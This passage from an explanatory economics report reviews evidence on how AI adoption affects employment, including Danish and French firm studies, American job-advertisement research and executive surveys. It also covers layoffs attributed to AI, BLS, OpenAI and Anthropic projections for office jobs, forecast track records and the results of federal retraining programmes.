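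Worse-prepared graduates probably don't explain the fall in customer support employment, since many of these jobs don't require a degree. Offshoring is harder to rule out, because companies were sending phone support abroad long before chatbots, and American payroll records can't show whether a job went to an AI system or to a call centre in another country.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that, among jobs that are hard to do from home, employment of young workers grew more slowly in the more exposed ones, such as bank teller and receptionist. Offshoring probably doesn't explain the whole overall gap, then. This is weaker evidence about call centres, because phone and chat support is easy to move abroad.

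## Comparisons of firms and workers that use AI with those that do not

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 19% gap for young American workers in payroll records that don't show which employers use AI, so researchers can't use them to distinguish a bank that stopped hiring trainees because a language model now drafts its reports from one that stopped because borrowing became expensive. Researchers in Denmark, France and the United States have tried to tell such firms apart by finding out who uses AI and following what happens to their staff.

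### A different question

Comparing adopters with non-adopters shows whether accountancy firms that use AI have done worse than those that don't, whereas comparing occupations shows whether accountants have done worse than roofers since AI arrived. Both kinds of accountancy firm faced the same rise in interest rates and recruited from the same pool of graduates, so neither factor is likely to explain much of a gap between them.

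However, this comparison misses any effect that AI has on both groups alike. Suppose every law firm in a city expects AI to do paralegals' work by next year and hires 10% fewer paralegals, though only half of the firms have bought AI software. The comparison would show no difference between adopters and the rest, even though the prospect of AI caused the whole fall in hiring. The comparison can also overstate AI's effect. If an adopter takes clients from a rival without AI, the rival's staff shrinks, and AI seems to create jobs that it has only moved. Economists call the shared effect that the comparison misses the "missing intercept".

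Adopters also differ from other firms from the start. Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, in *Who Adopts AI?*, found that Danish firms are more likely to adopt AI if they are large, have good digital systems and employ educated staff. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, found that Danish workers who use chatbots with their employer's encouragement earn about 9% more than similar workers who don't use them, but pay records show that the whole difference existed before ChatGPT came out. A simple comparison would wrongly attribute it to AI, so researchers use difference-in-differences here too, and check for pre-trends.

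### Danish workers and workplaces up to the end of 2024

In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard worked with Statistics Denmark to survey workers in 11 exposed occupations, including office clerks, accountants, software developers and teachers. They invited 115,000 workers through their digital mailboxes, and about 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered. The researchers linked the answers to monthly records of pay, hours and occupation up to December 2024. About 43% of employers encouraged staff to use chatbots, and 6% banned them.

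Since ChatGPT's release, the pay and hours of chatbot users have changed about as much as those of non-users, with a margin of error that rules out an average effect above 2%. There was also no effect on pay for people who used a chatbot every day or for those who said it saved them more than an hour a day. In a survey, 97.7% of users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings.

Workplaces that encouraged chatbots also had no unusual change in total hours, hiring or departures. Yet early-career jobs in several exposed occupations have fallen in Denmark, much as they have in the United States. Across the exposed occupations, the share of early-career workers fell by about 0.6 percentage points from a base of about 8%. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that workplaces encouraging chatbots could explain at most 0.14 points of this, less than a quarter. They multiply 0.33 points, the largest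 fall within their margin of error at such a workplace, by the 43% of workplaces that encourage chatbots.

The calculation is good evidence that adopters didn't cause most of the fall, but it doesn't rule out AI as a cause. Like the law firms in the example, employers may have stopped hiring beginners because they expected AI to do the work, whether or not they used it. Humlum and Vestergaard mention this as a possible explanation, along with the state of the economy.

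About 17% of users took on entirely new tasks because of chatbots where the employer promoted their use, and about 8% did where it did not. Roughly a third of the new AI-related work was checking AI's output or dealing with ethics and compliance. These are the new tasks that Acemoglu and Restrepo's reinstatement effect predicts, though some are not clearly an improvement. Many teachers, for example, reported that they now have to detect homework written by AI.

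Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks. Suh and Oh, however, concluded from their Korean survey that workers took most of the gain as leisure. Both studies rely on workers' own reports, and people may be reluctant to admit to longer breaks.

The one difference in the official records was that chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation, often into IT support or office work. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes, but too few people switched to raise the average user's pay. Chatbots may have helped the switchers get jobs they lacked the experience for, or people who are new to a job may find chatbots more useful. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

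### Danish firms that started using AI in 2023

Economists at Denmark's central bank reached a different result for firms. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, used Statistics Denmark's survey of firms' technology, which kept its question about AI in 2022 when the EU dropped it. This let them identify firms that first reported using AI in 2023 and track their staff numbers monthly. The sample has about 4,000 firms with some 800,000 workers.

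Because adopters are larger and employ more people in exposed occupations, the researchers didn't compare their staff numbers directly with other firms'. They used each firm's employment in 2021 and 2022 to estimate the path it was on, then measured how far it departed from that path:

gap = (adopters' departure from their path) − (non-adopters' departure from theirs)

Suppose a firm had 50 staff at the start of 2023 and had been growing by 5% a year. At that rate, it would have about 58 by the end of 2025. If it ends up with 15% fewer than that, it has 49. It could get there without dismissing anyone, by replacing all but one of the people who left.

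Relative to non-adopters, employment at firms that adopted AI was on average about 6% below its path after two years and 11% below by late 2025. The gap comes entirely from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent staff, where employment was about 15% below its path. These firms hired less but didn't lose more people, and the fall was sharpest among young graduates. Adopters' employment in exposed occupations fell about 25% below its path, compared with 7% in other occupations. Larger adopters kept their total staff on its path but moved jobs out of exposed occupations. Wages didn't change.

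Bonin and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. An owner who wants a leaner firm may buy AI tools and stop hiring as part of the same plan. The method also depends heavily on data from 2021 and 2022, when many firms were recovering from the pandemic. A firm that grew unusually fast in those years would probably fall short of its path even without AI. If adopters included more such firms, the estimated gap would be too large. The fact that both groups kept to their paths before 2023 is only weak support for the method, because the researchers estimated the paths from those years. The concentration of the gap in exposed occupations is better evidence, since a general slowdown would probably have affected other jobs just as much.

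The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. In *Prompting Change* (2026), slides for a June talk, the same researchers estimated a fall of about 8% over two years. Their estimate increased to about 14% when they reweighted the non-adopters to resemble the adopters more closely.

The adopters that shrank are too small to affect Denmark's total employment. Exposed industries have lost jobs, but only about a quarter of that loss comes from adopters doing worse than similar firms. The rest comes from these industries having more firms that are shrinking with or without AI. In Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026), Signe Krogstrup, a governor of Denmark's central bank, says that people who would have joined the adopters seem to have found jobs elsewhere.

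### Why the two Danish results differ

| | Humlum and Vestergaard | Bonin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Adopters | Workers who use chatbots, and workplaces that encourage them | Firms that first reported using AI in 2023 |
| Sample | 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 exposed occupations | About 4,000 firms, in all occupations |
| Records end | December 2024 | Late 2025 |
| Employment at adopters | Within 2% of other workplaces | 11% below path (15% at firms with fewer than 100 staff) |
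| Pay | No difference | No difference |

The extra year of data explains only part of the difference. The central bank's gap widened steadily, but it was already about 6% at the end of 2024, three times the largest effect consistent with Humlum and Vestergaard's figures.

The studies also define adopters differently, which probably matters more. At workplaces where the employer did nothing to promote chatbots, 41% of workers had used one at work and 7% did so daily. Where employers encouraged them, 18% used one daily. Humlum and Vestergaard were comparing more use with less use, which makes any effect harder to see. Bonin and colleagues compared firms that reported AI with firms that reported none. Some of the workplaces that encouraged chatbots in late 2024 had also probably started only months before the records end, whereas every adopter in the central bank's study had begun by the end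 of 2023.

Firm size also matters, because an average over workplaces of every size would show a weaker effect if only small firms hired less. The results on individual workers can't show reduced hiring at all, since Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed only people who had a job in June 2024, which left out graduates whom nobody had hired.

Humlum and Vestergaard provide better evidence on how chatbots had affected users' pay by 2024, while the central bank's study provides better evidence on early adopters since then. Both studies will become harder to repeat as more firms adopt AI. Danmarks Nationalbank's *AI og arbejdsmarkedet* (2026) reports that 59% of Danish firms use AI, and Bonin and colleagues think firms still without AI in 2025 are no longer a fair comparison group.

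### France and other European countries

In October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported in *Generative AI*, a study from the Banque de France (the French central bank), that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. But total employment at firms that reported using AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment at other firms. Fewer contracts also ended, which helps explain how hiring could fall without a clear drop in staff numbers.

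The French press reported larger-sounding numbers from the study. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reported 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29, and Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reported a 28% drop in junior hiring in office occupations. These figures don't measure the effect of AI, because young people's hiring also fell in less exposed occupations. Journal du Net links the drop to how easily people can do a job remotely, but Lambert and Schindler see remote work as a rival explanation to AI, so the link doesn't strengthen the case that AI is responsible.

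Other comparisons of European firms find no loss of jobs. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, studied more than 12,000 firms in the EU and the United States. Because successful firms may be more likely to adopt AI, they predicted each European firm's adoption from the rate among similar American firms. They estimate that AI raised output per worker by 4% and did not reduce employment. This method assumes that American adoption rates are linked to European firms' employment only through AI. If the same boom raised adoption in America and sales in Europe, the result would be too favourable.

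In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lebastard and Sondermann of the European Central Bank used a survey of 5,000 firms to compare those that use AI with those that don't. They accounted for differences in size, age, profitability and other characteristics, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI not yet replacing jobs in Europe, ECB study finds* (2026).

AI's effect on a firm's employment may depend more on how the firm uses it than on whether it uses it. Aghion, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand*, found that French firms' employment and sales rose after they adopted AI. Employment grew at firms that used AI for purposes such as computer security, but fell at firms that used it for administrative processes, which are a large part of white-collar computer work.

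### American firms that advertise for AI specialists

American researchers have no official record of which firms adopted AI in 2023, so Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, identified adopters from job advertisements. They searched almost 200 million advertisements for AI terms, then used a language model to pick out those for a "GenAI integrator", someone who would build generative AI into the firm's work or run it. They counted a firm as an adopter if it posted at least one such advertisement. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so, which was 3.7% of the 281,000 firms in the sample, and these firms had about 16% of the jobs.

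The researchers followed these firms' staff through LinkedIn profiles, which a data company had sorted by seniority. Junior employment at adopters and non-adopters moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022. It then fell at adopters, and after six quarters was about 9% lower relative to non-adopters. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters than at non-adopters since 2015, and continued to do so.

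A firm in trouble might cut staff of every kind, so Hosseini and Lichtinger also compared juniors with seniors inside the same firm:

effect = (juniors' change − seniors' change at adopters) − (juniors' change − seniors' change at non-adopters)

If junior staff fell by 6% and senior staff grew by 4% at adopters, while both grew by 1% at non-adopters, the effect would be −10 percentage points. Anything that changed all of a firm's jobs equally does not affect the result. With the real data, this method also gives a fall of roughly 9%.

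The fall in junior staff at adopting firms came mainly from slower hiring. Juniors already at these firms became less likely to leave and slightly more likely to be promoted. Tasks that AI can do also disappeared from the firms' advertisements for junior jobs, but not for senior jobs. The advertisements are more direct evidence of how AI affects junior employment than staff numbers are, because they show which tasks employers stopped asking beginners to do.

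Hosseini and Lichtinger use a task model to explain why employers might want fewer beginners even though beginners gain most from AI in experiments. Suppose a firm's output is fixed and its juniors do ten tasks that each take one worker. If AI takes over three of the tasks and makes juniors 20% more productive at the other seven, the firm needs 7/1.2, or 5.8, juniors. If AI also lets juniors take over one task from senior staff, the firm needs 8/1.2, or 6.7. Demand for juniors still falls by a third, even though each produces more. The researchers found little sign that senior tasks had moved to juniors. The model leaves out any growth in sales, which could restore some of the jobs.

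The main doubt is about timing, because junior employment began to fall in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have handed much work to AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for work they expected AI to do soon. If so, the decline may be temporary at firms that expected too much. Adopters, many of them presumably technology companies, may instead have been cutting back after hiring too many people during the pandemic. The result held when Hosseini and Lichtinger compared firms within the same industry and when they tested whether junior employment at adopters responds more strongly to interest-rate changes.

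The measure also misses firms whose employees use chatbots without a specialist in charge. These firms end up in the comparison group, which probably makes the estimate too small. A firm that advertises for an AI specialist has decided to change how it works, so its experience may not apply to an accountancy practice that has just bought chatbot subscriptions.

American adopters are mostly larger firms, whereas in Denmark only the smaller adopters shrank. The American and Danish results conflict less when staff are divided by type, because large Danish adopters also moved jobs out of exposed occupations while keeping their total size.

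### What executives report

Several research teams have asked managers how AI affected their firms. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of their firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported that it had not affected employment or productivity over the past three years. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI themselves, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

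They expected larger effects over the next three years, predicting on average that AI would raise their firm's productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and cut employment by 0.7%. Employees expected AI to raise employment by 0.5%.

These answers don't contradict the Danish central bank's finding, because executives know their plans better than they know what they would have done without AI. The owner of the 50-person firm in the earlier example would see a staff of 49 and could honestly report no effect, since her records don't include the nine people she might otherwise have hired.

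A survey of about 7,000 firms in France in early 2026 found that about 67% of those with at least 20 staff used generative AI, but only 31% of the users had seen productivity gains (Genre and Parpais, 2026). Firms expected a moderately negative effect on employment over three years and no significant fall in their selling prices. The lack of price cuts would be bad for jobs, because in the price-elasticity example only lower prices brought in extra work.

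Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. Larger companies expected AI to reduce their staff, while smaller ones expected modest gains. The Danish records show the reverse for firms that adopted AI early. Larger companies may take longer to act on their plans. Baslandze and colleagues also found that routine clerical roles were declining and demand was shifting towards skilled technical ones.

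### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Starting in January 2026, dozens of the largest American companies announced layoffs of tens of thousands of office staff in total, and many of the companies cited AI. Analysts offered other explanations, such as tariffs, offshoring and the hiring of cheaper workers on temporary visas. Even 90,000 layoffs would be less than 0.06% of the 155.5 million people on American payrolls, so layoffs on this scale can be disastrous for the workers affected without being visible in national figures.

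Some companies' claims that AI caused their layoffs are probably true. DG Trésor, the French Treasury, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), finds that the first redundancies attributable to AI are mainly in finance and IT, the industries most exposed to it. But it also warns that companies sometimes cite AI to hide other reasons for cutting jobs. Crediting AI can let a chief executive present the cuts as progress instead of admitting to weak sales or to having hired too many people in 2021.

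Companies can also have a reason to keep quiet about AI's role in layoffs. Staff who believe they will lose their jobs to AI may refuse to use it, and politicians may take an interest. A count of layoffs that companies blame on AI could therefore be too high or too low.

A company that cuts jobs "because of AI" may already have a system that does the work, may expect to have one within a year, or may be cutting staff to pay for its spending on AI. In the last case, the jobs cut need not be ones that AI can do. Only the first case is evidence of what AI can do now.

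In Hosseini and Lichtinger's data, which run to early 2025, junior staff at firms that adopted AI became less likely to leave than those at other firms. But in an April 2024 survey they cite, 78% of 804 American hiring managers had expected AI to lead to layoffs of recent graduates. The Danish and French studies also find less hiring rather than more dismissals. An official count of AI layoffs would therefore miss most of the change these studies detect, since companies do not announce when they leave a trainee post unfilled.

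An outsider judging a particular company's claim would need to know whether the dismissed staff's team had used AI for its main tasks before the cuts, and whether the work still gets done without them. It would also help to know whether the company later advertises the same jobs, perhaps in a country with lower wages. Announcements seldom include any of this, although job advertisements are public.

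## Projections and scenarios for office jobs

The employment records end in mid-2026, so any figure for 2030 or 2035 depends on assumptions about the years in between. A projection is a calculation of what would happen if stated assumptions held, while a forecast is a claim about what will happen. Most well-known figures for office jobs are projections, and their makers say so, but readers easily mistake them for forecasts.

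Projecting how AI will change the number of office jobs requires assumptions about how much office work AI will be able to do, how much of it firms will hand over, whether cheaper work will bring in more customers, and how fast people who lose their jobs will find new ones. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, OpenAI and Anthropic make very different assumptions, which is a large part of why their results differ.

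### The Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2025 to 2035

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects American employment ten years ahead every year. Its latest figures, in *Employment Projections* (2026), start from the size of the labour force. The Bureau uses that to project the whole economy, then output and jobs in each industry, and finally jobs in each occupation. It adjusts an occupation's projection for a new technology only where it finds convincing evidence that the technology will move employment away from its past trend.

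The Bureau assumes that productivity will grow much as it has in the past. It also assumes full employment in 2035, so the projections can't show mass unemployment whatever AI does. If AI made every industry 20% more productive than expected, the Bureau's method would raise projected output and leave every employment figure unchanged. The employment figures would change only if productivity rose more in some industries than in others, and the Bureau has no data to estimate such differences. It warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster than it used to.

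On these assumptions, total employment grows by 3.5%, from 170.3 million to 176.2 million, after growing by 10.9% in the previous decade. The Bureau's method derives total employment from the number of people available to work, so the slowdown is not an estimate of AI's effect. Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026) notes that other reports have linked slower job growth to the fall in immigration.

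The mix of jobs is more informative. The table lists the Bureau's figures for broad groups and some figures for single occupations, most of which come from TechInformed.

| Group or occupation | Projected change in jobs, 2025–35 |
|---|---|
| Data scientists | +35% |
| All computer and mathematical occupations | +7.3% |
| Web developers | nearly +4% |
| All occupations | +3.5% |
| Sales occupations | −1.4% |
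| All office and administrative support | −4.0% (752,100 jobs) |
| Customer service representatives | −5% (141,800 jobs) |
| Data entry keyers | −26% |
| Word processors and typists | −34% |

Web developers and customer service representatives are both in the Bureau's highest exposure category, yet it expects web developer jobs to grow and customer service jobs to shrink. AI is only part of the reason for the declines. For example, the Bureau attributes the loss of data entry jobs to AI, older machine learning, mobile data capture and software that reads printed text.

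*Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics made most of its AI-related changes to the projections in computing, the arts and media, business administration and law. The Bureau kept the changes cautious, reasoning that technology has usually changed occupations gradually. The projections are a reasonable picture of the next decade if AI turns out to be like earlier office technology, but they can't show whether it will be.

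### OpenAI's sorting of 921 occupations

Exposure scores don't show which occupations will grow and which will shrink. *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026) is OpenAI's attempt to tell them apart. It covers almost all American employment and combines three judgements about each occupation.

Richmond first considers whether AI could do much of an occupation's work, using the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. Richmond then considers whether the occupation needs a person because the law requires a licensed human to take responsibility, the service depends on trust or care, or somebody has to be physically there. Court reporters, for example, are among the most exposed occupations, but in most jurisdictions a human must certify the transcript. A preference for human contact doesn't count, so customer service representatives aren't treated as protected, even though some callers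 would rather talk to a person.

The third judgement is how much demand responds to price. This elasticity determined whether jobs grew or shrank in the worked example at the start. Richmond had OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 estimate how much more of an occupation's output people would buy if it became 10% cheaper. The model rated demand for the work of software developers and graphic designers among the most elastic, and demand for the work of firefighters among the least. By the earlier formula, a 10% rise in output per worker increases employment by about 5% at an elasticity of 1.5 and cuts it by about 5% at 0.5.

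| Group | Share of jobs | Why an occupation falls here | Exposure in theory | Exposure in ChatGPT records | Change in unemployment rate, early 2024 to early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | 18% | Exposed, little extra demand, no strong need for a person | 90.0% | 23.8% | +0.3 points |
| Will reorganise | 24% | Exposed, little extra demand, still needs a person | 67.1% | 14.9% | +0.3 points |
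| Grows with AI | 12% | Exposed, and lower prices bring in enough extra work | 72.4% | 22.7% | +0.3 points |
| Less immediate change | 46% | No clear pressure in the near term | 27.4% | 6.4% | +0.6 points |

The 18% comes to roughly 27 million jobs. Some jobs in the 24% may also be cut, since a firm that must employ lawyers may need fewer of them if each handles more cases. Richmond says the shares show where pressure may appear first and are not forecasts of job loss.

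The ChatGPT records distinguish exposed jobs from unexposed ones, as the older ratings already did, but they don't support the framework's most important step, which is dividing the exposed jobs into those AI is supposed to eliminate and those it is supposed to multiply. Richmond presents the records as support for the framework because use is about three times as high in the high-risk group as in the jobs that face less immediate change. But recorded exposure is almost the same in the jobs AI is supposed to eliminate (23.8%) and those it is supposed to multiply (22.7%).

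That division depends heavily on the elasticities, which Richmond calls the least directly observed part of the framework. For teachers, a Wisconsin study estimated an elasticity of 0.72, while GPT-5.4's estimates ranged from 0.3 to 0.45. An error of that size would matter little for teachers, whose elasticity is below 1 either way, but it could move an occupation with an elasticity near 1 from one group to another. Unemployment doesn't yet fit the groups, because it has risen most among workers in the jobs that Richmond expects AI to affect least.

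### Anthropic's three scenarios

Richmond's groups don't include dates or numbers of jobs lost. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the Anthropic Institute, provides both. Its model uses assumptions about AI to project wages, output and unemployment at the start of 2030. The model divides workers into cognitive occupations, which AI affects directly, and all others, which it doesn't. The cognitive group includes 62.4% of workers and is much broader than white-collar computer work, since it also covers nurses, schoolteachers and shop cashiers.

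| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of the work on those tasks for which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI (the product of the two) | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of that work that AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
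| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Results for 2030** | | | |
| Output, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Cognitive jobs, compared with mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

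Reports that AI could eliminate one in five white-collar jobs in four years come from the extreme scenario. Korinek and colleagues assign no probability to any of their three scenarios. They estimate that in mid-2026 AI can affect 14% of tasks and that people use it for a tenth of the work on those tasks, or 1.4% of all work. Over three and a half years, that share would have to triple in the modest scenario and grow more than twentyfold in the extreme one.

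For every 100 people in the labour force, the extreme scenario removes about 13 cognitive jobs and adds about five in other occupations, leaving about eight more people unemployed. The transition is slow because Korinek and colleagues assume that a displaced software engineer can't quickly become an electrician or a nurse. In the extreme scenario, they assume such moves are about four times as hard as they are now.

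The number of jobs lost also depends on how quickly office pay falls when employers need fewer people. Korinek and colleagues assume that the gap between actual pay and the pay that would keep everyone employed halves each year. They then rerun the extreme scenario with other speeds:

| How fast cognitive pay adjusts | Cognitive jobs | Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | Cognitive unemployment |
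|---|---|---|---|
| At once | −1.3% | −42.2% | 2.6% |
| Gap halves every year (main version) | −21.5% | −11.5% | 17.9% |
| Gap halves in about seven years | −28.5% | +2.8% | 24.0% |

With the same AI and the same adoption, the model can project that more than a quarter of cognitive jobs disappear, or that almost none do but pay falls by two-fifths. The headline figure of one in five therefore depends partly on a guess about how readily salaries fall.

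Another assumption rules out growth in office work in these scenarios. Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity between tasks at 0.5, so when AI makes contract reviews cheaper, customers never buy enough extra reviews to keep the same number of reviewers busy. They acknowledge that published estimates range from below 1 to above 1. Richmond's framework, by contrast, has 12% of jobs growing because lower prices raise demand enough to require more workers. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language guide to the model, reports that some outside reviewers questioned whether exposed occupations would shrink. Some also thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show.

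The model can't account for the fall in hiring of beginners, which is the clearest finding in the employment records. It assumes that everyone in the cognitive group earns the same wage and that new workers join each group in proportion to its size, so it treats a trainee and a partner in a law firm as interchangeable. It also leaves out the recession that could follow if millions of unemployed people stopped spending, and any rapid progress in robots.

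Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI will be able to do, how much people will use it and how long displaced workers will take to find new jobs. When they put the answers into the model, the median result was close to the substantial scenario, with cognitive employment down by 4.2%. The survey shows what the public expects, but most respondents have no special knowledge of how fast firms will adopt AI.

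### Amodei's prediction and the economists who expect less

Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario resembles an earlier warning from the same company. In May 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% in one to five years. He told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that in one possible future, cancer is cured, the economy grows at 10% a year and a fifth of people have no job. He expected companies to move from using AI as a helper to having it do the work itself, perhaps within a couple of years.

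Amodei's emphasis has since moved back and forth. In January 2026 he wrote that AI was a "general labor substitute for humans" (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained*). In May he suggested that if AI automated 90% of a job, people would spend all their time on the other 10% and produce ten times as much. That would preserve employment only if customers bought about ten times as much, which requires a demand elasticity of at least 1. In June he again argued that significant, lasting job loss might be inherent in the technology.

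Unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, a little over a year after Amodei's prediction. Reaching 10% would take roughly ten million more unemployed people. Only the extreme one of Anthropic's three scenarios reaches his range, at 11.9%. So far, his forecast for beginners is right about the direction of the change but not its size. In US payroll records, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the more exposed occupations fell by about 11% in three and a half years, and other causes may account for some of that. His prediction covers the five years to May 2030, so it hasn't failed yet.

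Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics and one of Korinek's co-authors, wrote in July 2026 that he didn't expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher in a year's time. He points out that Claude doesn't handle all the tasks of any occupation in O*NET, and that complex work still needs people who can direct the system and catch its mistakes. He and Amodei disagree less about dates than it seems, because McCrory's statement covers the period to mid-2027, and in the model he helped build, almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027.

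Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expects a small effect over a longer period. The modest scenario's 1.6% gain in output is already slightly above his estimate, according to Korinek and colleagues. A short calculation with their model shows how impressive technology can have small effects:

productivity gain ≈ labour's share of income × share of work done with AI × gain on that work

In the modest scenario this is 0.60 × 0.04 × 0.30, or about 0.7%, where 0.30 is the 35% gain expressed as a logarithm. Better AI raises the last number, but the result stays small as long as people use AI for only 4% of their work. Acemoglu's side of the argument is therefore mostly a claim about the share of work people use AI for.

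The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar view from the history of technology. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) restates their case that AI's effects will spread slowly, as those of earlier general-purpose technologies did, though it stresses that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Amodei would reply that AI differs from those technologies in its speed and in the number of occupations it affects at once. Early adoption figures do not settle the disagreement, because AI use at work has grown quickly but from a very low level.

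### How earlier forecasts have fared

Forecasts of job losses have often been too high or too early. Many people took Frey and Osborne's 2013 estimate of 47% as a prediction of unemployment, though it described only what machines could do. Total employment then grew by 10.9% between 2015 and 2025. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) also lists as missed Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The 20% success rate it reports means little, because the anonymous website had graded only five predictions, chosen because they were widely publicized.

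The Bureau of Labor Statistics' cautious method seems to have underestimated job losses in at least one occupation. In the previous round of projections, *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (2026) put the loss of customer service jobs at 153,700 over ten years. The Daily Herald reports that the Bureau's employer survey showed a fall of 130,180, or 4.8%, in the year to May 2025 alone. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the projection includes self-employed people and the survey doesn't, and one year's losses can reverse. Even so, a fall in one year equal to about 85% of the projected ten-year decline suggests that the Bureau's adjustment was too small. The Bureau now projects a loss of another 141,800 jobs by 2035.

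The error varies across office jobs. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) follows 18 occupations, with about 10 million jobs in total, that the Bureau had flagged as exposed to AI. Employment in the group fell by 0.2%, or about 20,000 jobs, in the same year, while overall employment rose by 0.8%. Growth elsewhere in the group, including among medical secretaries, must therefore have offset most of the losses in customer service.

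Forecasts have tended to underestimate what AI would be able to do. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that the public and superforecasters, people with the best record of predicting world events, underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests reading a leader's "six months" as six to 18 months. He also underestimated progress in his own March 2025 projection for the end of 2026.

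Epoch AI found smaller errors when it checked forecasts for 2025 alone. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks and so comes closest to office work, forecasters expected 60% and the best model reached 72.6%. On a cybersecurity test, forecasters were off by 20 points. The period Todd checked runs well into 2026, when progress was faster, which may explain much of the difference.

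A good record of predicting AI capabilities doesn't carry over to predicting job losses. A laboratory's leaders see their next model before anyone else, but they have no similar advantage in predicting whether an insurance company will reorganise its claims department. Before a higher test score leads to a lost job, a company has to buy the software, let it use company records, assign someone to check the results and decide not to hire. If Amodei's one to five years needed the same stretching as Todd's six months, the range would become one to fifteen years, and nobody could tell whether he was right before 2040.

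OpenAI and Anthropic sell the technology whose effects they describe, which could bias their figures either way. A forecast of mass replacement advertises the product to employers and investors, while a mild one may calm the public and legislators. When critics told Amodei that he was "just hyping it up", he answered that they should ask what would happen if he was right. He also suggested a tax of perhaps 3% on AI companies' revenue from use of their models, which he said was not in his economic interest.

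The calculations differ in how much outsiders can check. Korinek and colleagues published their equations and every parameter value, along with a tool that lets anyone substitute their own values. Richmond's results rely on ChatGPT records that only OpenAI holds and on the judgements of an OpenAI model, with further details of the method promised for a later appendix. Anthropic also sent its draft to outside economists, including Acemoglu, and changed the model in response to some of their criticisms, though it did not ask them to endorse the conclusions.

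## Retraining and income support for displaced workers

Unemployment rises so far in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario partly because displaced office workers are slow to move into other occupations. Governments pay for retraining to speed up such moves, and they support people's incomes in the meantime. The United States has done both for more than 60 years, so there is plenty of evidence on what works. Most of it concerns people who had lost factory jobs or earned low wages, so it is a limited guide to what would help displaced accountants.

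### What federal training has achieved

The main federal programme for retraining adults runs under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, which replaced the similar Workforce Investment Act in 2014. The most rigorous test of it is a randomised trial of the older version, described in Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (2018). Between November 2011 and April 2013, Mathematica enrolled more than 35,000 job seekers at job centres in 28 randomly selected areas and assigned them to three groups. The first group could get every service, including money for training. The second could get one-to-one help from staff but no federal training money for 15 months. The third could use only the basic services open to everyone.

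Access to training money made no significant difference to earnings or employment over the next 30 months. However, only 31% of the people who could get the money used it, and many of those who couldn't found training elsewhere, so 50% of the first group and 41% of the second enrolled in some training. If training had raised the earnings of those extra trainees by 15%, average earnings for the whole group would have risen by only about 1.4% (0.09 × 15%), which a trial could easily miss. Mathematica calls the result inconclusive, though it suggests that the training didn't pay off within the period. Only 41% of people in the first group who trained for a specific occupation found a job in it.

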